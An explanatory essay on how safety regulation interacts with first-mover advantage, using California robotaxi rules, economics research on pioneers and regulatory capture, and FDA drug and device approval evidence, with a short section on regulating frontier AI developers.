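# First-mover advantage and compliance burden in regulated technology markets, and what they mean for frontier AI

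## What are first-mover advantage and compliance burden?

First-mover advantage is a lasting gain in profit or market share that a firm gets from entering a market before its rivals. Compliance burden is everything a firm takes on to follow a rule, including spending, staffing, product changes and delays. The two interact when a government writes safety rules for a young technology, because by then one firm may already be selling its product while another is still testing.

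In a recent case, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new safety rules for robotaxis (self-driving taxis) on April 28, 2026. Under the rules, a manufacturer must drive 50,000 test miles with a safety driver on board and then 50,000 more without one before it may apply to run a commercial service, according to the DMV's summary, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The manufacturer must also write a safety case, a structured argument that its hardware, software and operations are safe. The previous rules, from 2018, set no minimum mileage, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

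Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, is the early firm. The committee calls it the only company with a permit for driverless commercial service, though the same paper elsewhere counts "one or two". Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. In August 2026 it won approval to expand around San Francisco and Los Angeles and to enter Sacramento and San Diego (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*). Tesla is the late firm. In December 2026 every Tesla ride-hailing car in California still had a human safety driver, so the state treated the service like a limousine company, according to Teslarati's *Tesla, Zoox, Waymo get clear path for robotaxi airport pickups in California* (2026). Before Tesla can sell driverless rides there, it must meet mileage requirements that did not exist when Waymo started.

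The 50,000-mile requirement is easy for a company of Tesla's size to meet. TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait* reported that Tesla's fleet had added 620,000 unsupervised miles in about six weeks, mostly or wholly outside California. At that pace, the fleet would drive 50,000 miles in less than four days. Writing the safety case and waiting for the DMV to review it probably take much longer.

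Waymo's early start has also brought it trouble. In November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways after several drove into active construction zones, and the company filed two safety recalls, according to Asianet Newsable's *Zero To Sixty*. Cruise, another early entrant, lost its California permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian 20 feet in October 2023, and its owner, General Motors, later stopped funding it.

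Tesla has closed some of the gap with Waymo outside California. Nevada approved both companies on the same day in August 2026, with a first-year limit of 5,000 cars for Tesla and 1,000 for Waymo (Nevada Department of Business & Industry, *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications for Tesla, Waymo*, 2026). In Texas, Tesla's registered fleet grew from 42 cars in May to 1,302 in November, five more than Waymo's (Teslarati, *Tesla overtakes Waymo in Texas as Robotaxi fleet performs shock flip*, 2026). Registrations do not show how many cars carry passengers, and by September Waymo had completed over 200 million driverless miles, compared with Tesla's one million. California's rules may therefore explain part of Waymo's lead in that state, but Waymo had most of the lead before the rules existed.

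### Where the advantage comes from

A firm benefits from entering a market first only if something stops others from catching up. Lieberman and Montgomery (1988) surveyed the research in *First-Mover Advantages* and found three such obstacles.

One source of first-mover advantage is technological leadership. A firm that starts earlier gains experience sooner, which lowers its costs, and it may win the race for a patent. A second source is an early hold on scarce assets such as raw materials or good locations. The third is the switching costs that buyers face when they leave the first brand for a later one. They have to retrain staff, replace software that worked with the first brand or give up frequent-flyer points. *First-Mover (Dis)Advantages* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 1998) gave more weight than the pair's 1988 paper to network effects, which make a product more useful to each buyer as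 more people use it.

Followers have advantages that mirror the pioneer's. They can copy its innovations. In studies from the early 1980s, the economist Edwin Mansfield found that imitators could duplicate a patented innovation for about 65% of the pioneer's cost, and that they duplicated 60% of such innovations within four years. Lieberman and Montgomery (2012), in *First-mover/pioneer strategies*, cite these figures as evidence that followers free-ride on the pioneer's research. Followers can also learn from the pioneer's mistakes. Any rival can read about Waymo's recalls and test its own cars in closed freeway lanes before a regulator has to step in. Finally, followers can wait until demand is clearer and the industry has settled on a design, whereas the pioneer has to guess which design buyers will want and pay to teach them what the product is for.

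Pioneers face two other dangers over time. A new technology may make the pioneer's product obsolete, and the pioneer may be slow to respond because it has invested in the old one. Docutel made the original automatic teller machines. When banks came to need electronic transfers of funds, computer systems replaced its machines and the company was no longer a serious competitor.

Whether the pioneer's advantages outweigh the follower's depends heavily on the length of the exclusive period, during which the first firm sells without a direct rival. In their 1998 review, Lieberman and Montgomery concluded that first-mover advantages fade over time but are larger where competitors took longer to arrive. Competitors now arrive much sooner than they used to. One study of 46 major product innovations found that they took an average of nearly 33 years to arrive around 1900, and 3.4 years for innovations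 introduced between 1967 and 1986. A safety rule that delays the second firm counters this trend by lengthening the exclusive period.

### How pioneers have fared

Until the early 1990s, most studies found that pioneers did very well, with market shares of around 30%. Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, argued that these findings rested on flawed data. The two main databases covered only surviving businesses, so they left out pioneers that had failed. They also relied on companies' own accounts of when they had entered the market. In the larger database, PIMS, 52% of firms described themselves as pioneers, including several competitors in the same product category.

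Golder and Tellis used 450 articles and 125 books from the time to find out which firm was first to sell in each of 50 product categories, from sewing machines to camcorders. They could measure results in 36 of those categories. The firm people remembered as first had often come later. For example, Trommer's Red Letter came out 14 years before Miller Lite, which had a reputation as the first light beer.

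The study's "early leaders", the firms with the largest share during a market's early growth phase, entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer.

| | Pioneers in earlier studies | Pioneers in the historical study | Early leaders in the historical study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | left out of the data | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | about 30% | 10% | 28% |
| Still the market leader | almost half | 11% | 53% |

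The pioneers that survived had an average market share of 19%, so leaving out the failures accounts for a little under half of the drop from 30% to 10%. Golder and Tellis attribute the rest mainly to earlier studies counting successful latecomers as pioneers. Pioneers failed more often in durable goods, where technology changes faster (67%), than in goods that people use up and buy again (28%).

Early leaders' low failure rate partly reflects how the group is defined, because a firm counts as an early leader only if it has already won the largest share of a growing market. A typical firm entering 13 years late might not do as well.

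Lieberman and Montgomery also object that the results depend on how a market is defined. Golder and Tellis treat Xerox as a late entrant in copying machines, behind 3M's Thermofax. But Thermofax used coated paper, and Xerox was the first to sell a machine that copied onto plain paper. Golder and Tellis reply that if every improved version counts as a new market, every leader becomes a pioneer and the theory can't be proved wrong. Both points seem fair, and the same problem arises whenever someone asks who was "first" in AI.

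Whether a study finds a first-mover advantage depends heavily on its methods. In a 1997 analysis of 90 tests from 22 studies, Pieter VanderWerf and John Mahon examined four questionable choices: measuring success by market share, picking industries where an advantage was likely, ignoring how capable the firms were to begin with, and leaving out firms that had failed. They estimated that a study had an 8% chance of finding that pioneers did better if it made none of these choices, and a 99% chance if it made all four. Leaving out failed firms was the only choice without a statistically significant effect, which counts somewhat against Golder and Tellis's explanation.

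Market share is a poor stand-in for profit. William Boulding and Markus Christen found in 2003 that pioneers in the PIMS data earned more than followers for the first 12 to 14 years and less after that. Golder and Tellis did not measure profit, and they concede that some of their failed pioneers may have made good money before they closed. Lieberman concludes in UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs* that "on balance, first-movers don't do well", although being first is better in some circumstances. Anyone who argues that a safety rule entrenches the first firm therefore has to show that the firm had a durable lead.

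### What a rule costs

Compliance burden has three parts, and they fall differently on large and small firms and on early and late ones.

A fixed compliance cost is about the same for firms of any size. California's safety case is an example. If one costs $5 million to write, a firm with 1,000 cars pays $5,000 per car, while a firm with 100 cars pays $50,000 per car.

Some compliance costs grow with output. California requires each driverless car to have a two-way link that lets police and firefighters reach the company within 30 seconds. Every additional car needs the equipment, and a larger fleet needs more people to answer. Such costs give a large firm little or no advantage over a small one.

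Delay cost is the profit a firm loses because a rule makes it wait before it may sell. A company that would earn $2 million a month from driverless rides and waits six months for its permit loses $12 million, even if the application is free.

In symbols, the total burden is

B = F + vq + πT

where F is the fixed cost, v the extra cost per unit, q the number of units, π the monthly profit forgone and T the wait in months. Dividing by q gives the burden per unit, and F/q shrinks as the firm grows.

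A firm that is already selling its product no longer faces a delay in entering the market, but it can face delay again when it changes the product. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) explains that autonomous vehicle manufacturers in California need a modified permit for certain changes. This requirement applies equally to Waymo and other manufacturers.

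The formula leaves out a rule's effect on a firm's competitors. A firm may gain from a costly rule if its rivals pay more, an effect economists call raising rivals' costs. It may also lobby for such a rule, which is one route to regulatory capture, the shaping of rules to serve the regulated firms instead of the public.

### The main kinds of rule

Governments have six main tools for regulating a risky technology, and most real laws combine several.

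- Approval regulation forbids the sale of a product until a public body has judged it acceptable.
- Licensing gives a particular company permission to operate, usually with conditions, and the authority can take the permission away; Nevada's robotaxi permits work like this.
- Technical standards lay down what a product must be able to do, such as connect an emergency worker to the company within 30 seconds.
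- Disclosure rules make a firm report or publish information, for example how often its cars brake hard or get stuck in traffic.
- An audit requirement has someone outside the firm check its claims, and California comes close to one in letting the DMV consult "third-party experts" about a safety case, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).
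- Liability makes a firm pay for harm after it has happened.

Approval and licensing cause most of the delay, since the firm cannot sell until the authority decides. Disclosure and audit mostly add fixed costs, though some costs grow with the business. Liability requires no waiting and little paperwork, but its cost is hard to predict, and a small firm may go bankrupt before it has paid for the damage from a large accident.

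### Frontier AI developers

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. A general-purpose model can write software, answer medical questions and draft contracts, whereas a robotaxi's system only drives. Examples include OpenAI and Google in the United States and DeepSeek in China. Ball and Ramakrishnan counted five to ten such firms in the United States and put the cost of a frontier system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars (*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, 2025).

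Lawmakers need a more precise test than "near the highest capability". Many have used a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies to a model or its developer. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, set the threshold at 10^26 operations. It would have required developers above the threshold to submit safety plans, and would have let the state's attorney general seek damages if they caused a catastrophe by neglecting their duties.

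Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer a test that identifies the company, for instance by its annual spending on AI research. They point to o1-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in the same month as the veto. It outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly took too little computation to be covered by the bill. A test based on spending would have covered OpenAI regardless of the size of its latest model.

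## When does a safety rule help the first firm, and when the follower?

A safety rule changes the competition between two firms when it costs one firm more than the other or delays it longer. It can also change demand for the product, which may matter as much as the cost.

### Fixed costs favor the larger firm

Suppose a rule costs any firm $10 million a year to obey. A leader with $1 billion in revenue spends 1% of it on compliance, and an entrant with $50 million in revenue spends 20%. If both would otherwise have a 15% profit margin, the leader's profit falls from $150 million to $140 million, while the entrant goes from a profit of $7.5 million to a loss of $2.5 million.

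The economist Sam Peltzman sees regulation favoring large firms in drugs and banking, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). Large, established drug companies can bear the cost of proving to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a drug is safe and effective far better than small ones can. The Dodd-Frank financial reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to leave the business. Evidence from deregulation also fits this pattern. Rogers (2023), in *Regulating the Innovators*, found that when the FDA loosened its rules for some types of medical device and not others, innovation rose in the affected types, especially among small and inexperienced firms.

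The large firm is not always the first, though. A start-up that opens a new market has to pay the $10 million out of little or no revenue, while a big company that follows it can pay out of what it earns on other products. A fixed compliance cost therefore protects a pioneer only if the pioneer has already grown large or its followers are small.

### Waiting times

Approval regulation also affects the exclusive period, and here the order of entry matters directly. Let the first firm apply for approval in month 0 and the follower in month g. If approval takes a1 months for the first firm and a2 months for the follower, the first firm starts selling in month a1 and the follower in month g + a2. The exclusive period is the difference:

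E = g + (a2 − a1)

The table works this out for a follower that trails by 12 months, where a normal approval takes 20 months.

| Situation | First firm's wait (months) | Follower's wait (months) | Exclusive period (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval needed | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Equal waits | 20 | 20 | 12 |
| Follower waits 3.6 months longer | 20 | 23.6 | 15.6 |
| First firm waits 7.2 months longer | 27.2 | 20 | 4.8 |
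| First firm already selling when the rule arrives | 0 | 20 | 32 |

These inputs are illustrative. The 3.6 months comes from *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation* (Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and colleagues, 2010), a study of drugs. It is the extra wait associated with a one-standard-deviation rise in the logarithm of a drug's order of entry, so it describes a later entrant than the second drug in a market, which waited only about a week longer than the first. The 7.2 months comes from *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2016) and compares the first medical device of its kind with the next one.

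How much the same handicap hurts the first firm depends on g. If the follower trailed by only six months, a 7.2-month handicap would put the follower on the market first. If it trailed by three years, the first firm would lose a fifth of its exclusive period. Device makers seem to be closer to the second case. In *Essays in the Economics of Health Care*, the dissertation behind the later paper, Stern (2014) put the loss at 16 to 21% of a pioneer's expected exclusive period.

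Equal waits cancel out of the formula, but they still cost both firms money, and they cost the first firm more when it relies on a patent to keep followers away. A patent expires on a fixed date, so each month of assessment after filing means one less month of protected sales. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, a 2026 review, points out that European law gives drug makers some of this time back but gives device makers none. It describes a model in which three extra years of protection for the riskiest devices would raise development effort aimed at the EU by about 13%. That figure depends on the model's assumptions, but the mechanism is hard to dispute.

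A regulator may take longer over the follower because of regulatory capture, or because patients with an untreated disease press harder for the first drug than for the fifth, so the regulator hurries the first one. Carpenter, Zucker and colleagues found that the extra wait varied with the disease and not with the company, which fits pressure from patients better than capture. Early-entrant protection can therefore arise even if no company has sought it.

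### What the first firm teaches the regulator

A regulator may take longer to review the first firm's product because nobody has yet settled how to test it. The first firm pays for the studies, argues with the regulator about which results count, and waits for a decision. Followers can then see which tests the regulator accepted and design their own to match. If the first firm spends $10 million, including $4 million on working out the tests, a follower that copies them spends $6 million.

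Stern distinguishes between a regulator that doesn't understand a technology and one that understands it but has no agreed standard for judging an application. Implantable defibrillators, which correct a dangerous heartbeat with an electrical pulse, help to distinguish the two problems. The FDA approved the first one in 1984. From 1997 it put some redesigned models into new product categories, and the first device in each new category still took longer to approve, although the FDA had known for years how defibrillators worked. Across heart devices generally, technological novelty explained almost nothing about approval times once Stern accounted for whether a device was the first in its category.

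The missing standard seems to matter much more. Companies first applied to sell drug-eluting stents, small tubes that hold an artery open and release medicine, in 2002. The FDA published its criteria for judging them in 2008, after receiving applications for five such stents and approving four. Stern looked at nine such cases and found that later applicants were approved about 40% faster once the criteria were published, which was too late to help the earlier applicants. A regulator that publishes its criteria before anyone applies would remove much of the first firm's disadvantage, though it may not know enough to write good criteria that early.

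Followers have reason to want the first firm to succeed with the regulator, and Stern found a hint of this in the votes of the FDA's expert advisory committees. Committee members with financial ties to industry were 18% more likely to vote for a new device, mainly because members with ties to a *competitor* voted in favor. Their support makes more sense if the first approval makes the next one easier than if competitors want to block each other, although the votes can't prove the motive.

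Lawmakers can compensate the first firm by temporarily protecting it from competition. In the United States, the FDA shields some newly approved drugs from competing applications for a set period, separately from any patent, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Patents and Regulatory Exclusivities in Pharmaceutical Innovation* explains. This limits free riding, but only by lengthening the exclusive period.

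### Exemptions for existing products

A rule often exempts products that are already on sale, which is called grandfathering. In the last row of the table, the first firm has no wait because it started before the rule, while the follower waits the full 20 months, so the exclusive period grows from 12 months to 32.

US air-pollution law sets tighter standards for new plants than for old ones. Federal licensing of interstate truckers, which began in the 1930s, also favored existing firms by letting them file "grandfather" applications. By 1937 truckers had filed 83,107 of these and only 3,921 applications for new service. The number of licensed carriers then fell from about 21,000 in 1944 to under 16,000 in 1959, while the industry came to carry far more freight.

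Grandfathering protects whoever is selling when the rule takes effect, who may not be the pioneer. Golder and Tellis found that market leaders have often been later entrants, so a late rule would often have shielded a successful follower. The protection also lasts only as long as the old product does. If a firm must meet the new standard whenever it makes a major change, it has a reason to delay the change, but in a fast-moving technology the need to update soon outweighs that reason.

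### Why an industry asks for rules

The trucking figures come from *The theory of economic regulation* (Stigler, 1971). Stigler argued that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry" and serves mainly the industry's interests. People have associated the article with the idea of "regulatory capture" ever since, although Stigler never used the phrase in it, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

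An industry can ask the state for money, control over new entrants, curbs on substitute products or help in fixing prices. Stigler thought control over entry was usually worth more than money, because a subsidy attracts new firms that take a share of it. US quotas on imported oil cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices, and Stigler reckoned the industry would have been equally happy with $2.5 billion in cash. But refiners would have had to split the cash with every new refinery. Banks got control over entry more directly, through the federal agency that insures deposits, which had cut the rate at which new banks opened by 60%.

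Voters allow this because each loses only a little and would have to spend time finding out about it. The industry has a lot at stake and can offer a political party votes and money.

Stigler tested the theory on state weight limits for trucks in the early 1930s, when railroads were losing business to trucks. Limits were looser in states where farmers owned more trucks, where railroads ran longer hauls that trucks could not easily take over, and where the roads were better. These three factors explained about half of the variation in limits among states for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. A second test, on when states began to license 11 occupations, gave the theory less support. The theory predicted that states would license larger and more urban occupations sooner, but over half of the estimates were not statistically significant, and Stigler conceded that the results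 were "not robust".

That is weak support for such a broad claim, and a retrospective in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. Peltzman's later version is milder. According to Conversable Economist, he accepts that a rule may improve health or safety on balance and still weaken competition. On that view, a rule can hurt entrants even if nobody designed it to.

Stigler's theory also does not imply that the biggest firm always wins. Small firms have more influence in politics than they would in a market. Under the original oil quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4% of the oil they used each day, and the largest 3.8%. The theory explains why an industry might want to keep outsiders out, but explains much less about which firm inside it gains.

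### When a costly rule pays

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) analyzes when a firm gains from a rule that also costs it money. The model has one dominant firm and many small rivals that take the market price as given. Each rival produces until one more unit would cost as much to make as it sells for, so a rule that raises the rivals' costs makes them produce less. The dominant firm can then charge more without selling less.

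The dominant firm gains if, at its original output, the price it can charge rises by more than its own average cost. For small changes, the model's equations give a price rise of

Δp = ΔMC / (1 + ε / ((1 − s)η))

where ΔMC is the increase in what it costs the small rivals to make one more unit, and s is the dominant firm's market share. ε measures how sharply buyers cut back when the price rises, and η how sharply the small rivals expand when it does.

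Suppose a rule adds $1 to the dominant firm's average cost and $4 to its rivals' cost per unit. If the dominant firm has 60% of the market, the elasticity of demand (ε) is 1, and the elasticity of rivals' supply (η) is 2, the price rises by about $1.78. The dominant firm then earns about 78 cents more per unit after its own added cost. If buyers are more sensitive to price, with ε at 3, the price rises by only 84 cents and the dominant firm earns about 16 cents less per unit. A firm therefore has little to gain from burdening its rivals when customers can easily do without its product.

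Unlike a price war, this strategy does not require the dominant firm to lose money first, and the firm gains even if every rival survives. A mandatory product standard might cost it almost nothing. Salop and Scheffman show that even a rule that raises every firm's costs equally may raise the whole industry's profits, if entry is blocked and demand is insensitive enough to price. Followers already in the market would then share in the gain.

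Fixed costs, by contrast, do not change the cost of making one more unit, so a rival that pays $10 million for compliance and stays in business has no reason to sell less. The dominant firm therefore gains only if the cost drives a rival out or stops one from entering. Hviid and Olczak's *Raising rivals fixed costs* extends the theory to this case.

In the $10 million example, this condition is hard to meet. Suppose the entrant quits and the leader takes over all $50 million of its revenue, keeping 15% as profit. The leader gains $7.5 million a year but pays $10 million for the rule, leaving it $2.5 million a year worse off. It gains overall only if prices rise, or if the entrant would have grown to more than about $67 million in revenue. A leader might accept such a loss to be rid of a rival it expects to become dangerous, but it would have to be fairly confident about which rival that was.

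### A test on American factories

In *Predation through Regulation* (a 1985 working paper, published in a journal in 1987), Bartel and Thomas tested whether some firms had profited from rules that burdened others. They studied regulation by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which polices workplace safety, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

Bartel and Thomas argue that a rule can favor some firms in two ways. Those firms may pay less per unit to comply, or inspectors may enforce the rule less strictly against them. Bartel and Thomas expected large firms, unionized firms and firms in the "Frostbelt" states of the Northeast and Midwest to benefit. Large firms can spread fixed costs over more units. Unionized firms already had higher safety standards, which the rules forced on their non-union competitors. Frostbelt plants were older and so cost more to bring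 up to standard, but the EPA set stricter requirements for new plants and for plants in cleaner regions, and OSHA inspected Sunbelt industries more intensively.

They used data on US manufacturing industries from 1974 to 1978, with about 600 observations. They measured the burden of workplace rules by OSHA's fines, and the burden of environmental rules by each industry's spending on pollution control. They then estimated how the burden affected wages and profits, and whether the effect differed with an industry's plant size, unionization and location. Wages matter because a union may capture the gains before they show up as profit.

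In the simple version of the analysis, heavier regulation went with lower profits. The version that allowed for differences between industries found that regulation reduced both wages and profits in industries with small, non-union, Sunbelt plants. Moving from the least to the most Frostbelt industry raised the estimated effect of regulation by an amount equal to 5.4% of wages and 8.7% of profits. Moving from the least to the most unionized industry raised it by 12.8% of profits.

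Plant size mattered less than one would expect from the fixed-cost argument. Larger plants did better than small ones in the profit estimates, but the advantage stopped growing at about 200 workers. For an industry with average unionization and location, Bartel and Thomas estimated that regulation reduced profit at every plant size they reported. The wage results were stronger, and they trusted these more because their profit data were poor.

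The study has other limits. It compares industries rather than firms, so it can't show a particular company taking business from a particular rival. Fines are a rough measure of what it costs to make a factory safe. Bartel and Thomas did not weigh the rules' benefits, and they admit that this leaves their charge of "predation" incomplete. They also did not measure which firms had entered first. The regional result comes closest to addressing incumbents and entrants, since it partly reflects stricter standards for new plants.

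### Rules that make buyers trust a product

All of this assumes that the rule doesn't change how much of the product buyers want. But people may hesitate to buy something that could injure them, and a rule that requires convincing tests can lead them to buy it.

Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff (2009) modeled how this happens in *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence*. Neither the firm nor the regulator knows how good a product is, and the regulator's standard is higher than the firm's. Suppose the best estimate of quality is 3 out of 10, or 0.30, and the regulator requires 0.32, so the firm cannot get approval without a test. Under the model's rule for updating the estimate, a successful test raises it to 4 out of 11, about 0.36, which is enough for approval. A failed test lowers it to 3 out of 11, and the firm must test again or give up.

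Without the rule, the firm would have skipped the test to save money. The rule makes it produce evidence that buyers can use even if the average product is no better than before. In the model, buyers then try more products and switch more readily to better ones. This helps a follower with a superior product and hurts a pioneer that relied on buyers being too unsure to leave.

Coronary stents provide some evidence. Between 2004 and 2013, the United States required proof that a stent was effective as well as safe, while the European Union mostly required proof of safety. Grennan and Town (2019), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, followed stents that were on sale in Europe while their makers ran the extra trials for American approval. European doctors used these stents more, and less erratically, as the trials went on. Stents without such trials showed neither change. Grennan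 and Town estimate that the European market would shrink significantly if Europe required no testing at all.

Because of the testing, American doctors had fewer stents to choose from, an average of 11 compared with 39 in Europe, and stents that reached both markets arrived in the United States 10 months later. Even so, by the model's estimates, the American requirements were about right and Europe would have gained from longer trials. Stents may be a favorable case for testing requirements, because heart specialists read trial results closely. The study also could not show what happens without a safety standard, since both places had one.

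Who benefits from the added trust depends on what the test covers. A trial of one company's stent mainly helps that company. But if the first approval persuades buyers that a whole category is safe, followers benefit without paying for it, as they do with the test methods.

Trust also makes a company's motives harder to judge. In Salop and Scheffman's model, a firm may support a costly rule because it burdens rivals. But if the rule increases trust, and therefore demand, by enough, the same firm would support it even if every rival paid as much. A leading company's call for regulation, in AI or elsewhere, is therefore weak evidence that it is trying to shut others out, unless the rule would cost its rivals more or delay them longer.

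## What happened to early entrants in drugs and medical devices?

Economists know more about approval regulation in medicine than anywhere else, because the FDA keeps dated records of the products it has approved. The records show opposite patterns for drugs and devices. The first drug for a disease usually gets through a little faster than later ones, while the first high-risk device of its kind takes much longer than the next. Stern compared products that companies submitted between 1977 and 2007:

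| | Drugs | High-risk devices |
|---|---|---|
| Products approved | 693 | 847 |
| Disease or device categories | 187 | 249 |
| Average approval time (months) | 23.5 | 18.1 |
| Average for the first in a category (months) | 19.3 | 21.5 |
| Share given priority review | 44% | 10% |

### How the FDA approves a drug

Since 1938, a company has needed the FDA's approval to sell a new drug in the United States. The company first gets permission to test the drug on people and then usually runs three rounds of trials. Phase I tests mainly for harm, in 20 to 80 people. Phase II tests whether the drug works, in up to a few hundred people, and Phase III is meant to confirm the results in as many as 3,000.

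The company then files a new drug application, which contains the trial results, the proposed label and a description of how it will make the drug. FDA specialists review the application and may ask for more. If they find the drug "not approvable", the company can fix the problem and apply again. About a quarter of applications never succeed, according to a 1988 FDA figure that Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues (2004) cite in *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?* Reviews are faster now than the table shows, largely because a 1992 law let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers.

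### The 1962 efficacy requirement

The 1938 law required companies to show only that a drug was safe. Then thalidomide, a sedative that the FDA had declined to approve, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. In 1962 Congress gave the FDA more power and required companies to prove that their drugs were both safe and effective.

In 1973 Peltzman argued that the new requirement had done more harm than good, because patients lost far more by going without good drugs than they saved by not buying useless ones. The number of new drugs reaching the American market each year had fallen by more than half, and Peltzman blamed the law for nearly all of the drop.

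Critics replied that the number of new drugs had started falling before 1962, and that some of the missing drugs were the useless ones Congress wanted to stop. Britain offers a rough comparison because it didn't require proof of efficacy in the 1960s. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas found in 1978 that drug research had become less productive there too, though the fall was steeper in the United States. The 1962 law probably explains only part of the American decline.

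Small drug companies seem to have suffered most. *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) cites a 1990 study by Thomas, which found that the 1962 law had reduced innovation more at small companies than at large ones. Thomas concluded that the largest companies benefited overall, because the sales they gained from weaker competition outweighed their losses in research.

This is good evidence that an approval rule can favor big companies, but not that it favors early ones.

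### Why later drugs wait longer

Carpenter's 2004 model explains why early drugs get faster approval even if companies have no political power over the FDA. Patients do have political power, and the regulator wants to satisfy them while protecting its reputation for safety. It can't easily take back an approval, because recalling a dangerous drug means admitting a mistake.

While the regulator reviews a drug, evidence of harm builds up:

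X(t) = μt + σz(t)

X(t) is the harm observed by time t, μ is the drug's true rate of harm, σ is the amount of noise in the trials, and z(t) is a random term with mean zero and variance t. Dividing X(t) by t gives an estimate of μ with a typical error of σ/√t. The regulator has to wait four times as long to halve the error, so each extra month of review improves the estimate less than the month before.

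The regulator approves a drug once the benefit of approval exceeds the expected damage to its reputation plus the value of waiting for more evidence. The benefit depends on how many patients still want a treatment. Suppose 100,000 people have a disease and the first drug cures 60% of them. A second drug cures 70% of patients, but only 40,000 people are still ill, so it would cure 28,000. The regulator has less than half as much to gain from approving the second drug, so it can wait until it is surer that the drug is safe.

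AIDS drugs seem to fit the theory. After the FDA approved AZT in 1987, political pressure for new treatments eased. The next AIDS drugs took longer to approve, at least until 1992, though Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues consider them arguably better than AZT in many respects.

Carpenter, Zucker and colleagues tested the theory on 1,080 drugs that companies submitted between 1950 and 2006 and the FDA later approved. Approval times rose with order of entry throughout the period, by the 3.6 months per standard deviation described earlier. In Stern's replication on a smaller set of drugs, each later place in the order of entry added about 2% to the wait, so the tenth drug for a disease would wait about 20%, or nearly four months, longer than the first.

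The disadvantage for late entrants appears to have grown after the 1962 law. Hiring more reviewers under the 1992 law on fees didn't change it.

Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues tested whether companies with more political influence got faster drug approvals, as they should have if companies had captured the FDA. They studied 766 drugs from 1979 to 2000, including some the FDA never approved. Larger companies did get faster decisions. But tests of political influence, using data such as lobbying budgets and whether a company was foreign, gave no consistent support for capture.

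Up to 70% of the large companies' advantage came from two other causes: they were more often early entrants, and the FDA knew them from previous applications. Familiarity alone accounted for 30 to 55%. In Carpenter's model, familiarity can help even a company with a slightly worse safety record than average, because the regulator has less left to learn about the company. Familiarity can also help a late entrant that the FDA knows better than the start-up that came first.

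Lobbying budgets are a crude measure of influence and might miss subtler kinds of capture. Still, the study is a problem for Stigler's advice to infer a law's purpose from who gains by it, because a regulator that only wanted to please patients would benefit much the same companies as a captured one.

### Why the first device waits longer

High-risk devices, such as pacemakers and replacement heart valves, have needed FDA approval since 1976. Device makers, like drug companies, must provide clinical evidence that their products are safe and effective, but the form of that evidence varies much more for devices than for drugs.

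Stern estimates that the first device in a product category waited 7.2 months, or 34%, longer for approval than the first device whose maker applied after the pioneer had won approval. This estimate controls for the year, the medical specialty, priority review, the company and its experience with the FDA. An estimate using all 847 devices put the pioneer's extra wait at 5.7 months. Among second and later devices, order of entry made no clear difference to the wait.

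Some companies have fared much worse. In 2002, Acorn Cardiovascular thought it was close to approval for a device to shrink enlarged hearts, but the FDA recommended a much larger trial, which took three more years and cost the company $30 million.

For a typical device, Stern estimates that the extra 7.2-month wait cost the pioneer at least $6.7 million. Bringing a high-risk device to market costs $94 million on average, and $6.7 million is what investors could have earned on that sum elsewhere during the wait, at 11.5% a year. The $94 million comes from a survey of device companies, and the calculation treats all of it as already spent when the extra wait begins, so the $6.7 million estimate may be too high.

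Lost sales could matter more. Medtronic, the largest device maker, earned 38% of its 2013 revenue from products less than about three years old. If a typical device earns its money at that pace, a 7.2-month delay would cost about 8% of its lifetime revenue. Being first still had some value, since the average pioneer had 3.8 years on the market before a second product won approval, or 2.8 years for heart devices.

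Stern's finding that technological novelty hardly mattered is based on eight groups of heart devices, such as pacemakers and stents, which covered 36 FDA product categories. Being first in a product category added a delay of five to seven months, while being the first device in a whole group added no detectable delay. But the second estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect of several months.

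The evidence on published criteria is more direct. After the FDA published guidance on how it would judge drug-eluting stents and heart valves, average approval times fell from 15.4 months to 8.8 for stents and from 11.8 to 9.0 for valves. The full comparison is small, with 49 applications from before the guidance and only 15 from after it. The FDA might also have become faster with practice. But if practice were the main cause, we would expect approval times in the larger sample to have kept falling after the first device. They did not, so the guidance probably helped.

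Small companies have more trouble paying for a long wait for approval, and they were less likely to go first. In heart devices, the share of companies short of money was 25 to 52% lower among pioneers than among followers, depending on how Stern defined the term. FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices* reports that small companies made up 7 to 17% of pioneers in devices and 36 to 55% in drugs. The difference between devices and drugs fits Stern's explanation, but a new kind of heart device may cost more to develop than an improved one, whatever the FDA does.

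The delay may also be shorter today, because the FDA now has a Breakthrough Devices Program intended to bring innovative devices to patients sooner. *Breakthrough or Breakaway Innovation* (2026) examines this program.

### What happened when the FDA relaxed its rules

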